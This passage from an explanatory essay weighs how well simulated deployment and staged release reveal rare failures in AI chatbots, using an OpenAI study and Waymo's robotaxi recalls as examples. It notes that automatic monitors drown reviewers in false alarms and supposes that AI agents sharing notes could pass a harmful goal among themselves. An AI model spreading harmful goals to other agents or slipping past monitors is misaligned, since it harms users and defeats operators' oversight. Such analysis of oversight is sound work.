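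Simulated deployment comes close to the ideal of drawing test inputs from the same distribution as real ones, but the sample size, n, still limits how well it can measure rare behaviours. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, or 325,000 per release on average. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about three times in a sample of 325,000, about the same number as the serious crashes in Waymo's data. With three cases, the 95% interval for the rate is about 1 in 525,000 to 1 in 37,000. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have an 88% chance of not appearing in any of the 1.3 million.

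The sample also leaves out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's coding tool or its programming interface, and all conversations with attached files. A failure confined to those uses would not appear in the sample, however large it was. A fixed list of 20 behaviours covers only what somebody has thought of, so the researchers also searched for new kinds of misbehaviour.

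OpenAI points out that outside researchers generally cannot see production conversations, which are private. It therefore tested whether outside researchers could run the simulation on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from which Schwarzer and Niekum took their toxic prompts. A public collection can help with common behaviour, but it is limited to the conversations volunteers have shared, so it can miss rare requests.

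Failures in conversations leave evidence immediately, but they are also easier to miss than crashes. A crash leaves damage and usually a witness, while a dangerous answer may look like any other. Suppose an automatic monitor catches all 100 harmful conversations a day in the example above, but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would have to find the 100 among a million false alarms.

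### Releasing in stages

Kalra and Paddock suggested learning gradually from use, through pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Waymo has expanded in roughly this way, opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

Each stage can reveal failures that earlier ones did not. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district then documented 19 such cases from that school year, and Waymo announced a software recall in December. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported another recall, after several cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Crash statistics would not have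 revealed the school bus problem unless a car hit something, so other people had to notice it.

Heavier use of a program provides evidence of rare disasters sooner, but it also allows more harm before anyone can act on that evidence. Suppose the national health service from the earlier example introduces the clinic's catastrophic program in stages. The program causes one disaster per 100 million messages, so ten are expected in a billion messages, but the service can avoid most of them by shutting the program down after the first. If the program handles a million messages a day and the first disaster goes unnoticed for a week, the expected number of further disasters in that week is 0.07. If it handles a billion messages a day, ten disasters are expected by the end of the first day.

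If automated cars were 20% safer than human drivers, about 99 people would die over RAND's 11 billion test miles. Human drivers would have caused about 124 deaths over the same distance, so the trial itself would save about 25 lives. This is a strong argument for releasing the cars before anyone can be sure how safe they are, but it depends on two facts about driving. Automated cars replace human drivers, who already kill people at a known rate, and society can still stop the trial after any fatal crash.

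Neither fact necessarily holds for other systems. If a single disaster would be irreversible, stopping after the first one is too late. The health service will almost certainly have a disaster within a billion messages, whether it handles them in one stage or twenty. Smaller stages only postpone the disaster, unless a near miss, an inspection of the program or something else other than a failure gives a reason to stop in time.

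Staging can also fail when one error causes others. AI agents that share messages or stored notes might pass a harmful goal to each other, so an error that begins in one conversation could spread to many others before the operators see it. By contrast, a car that enters a construction site does not make other cars more likely to do so. Operators of AI agents would have to notice the first failure while it was still confined to a few agents, and a clean record from earlier stages would not be evidence that they would.
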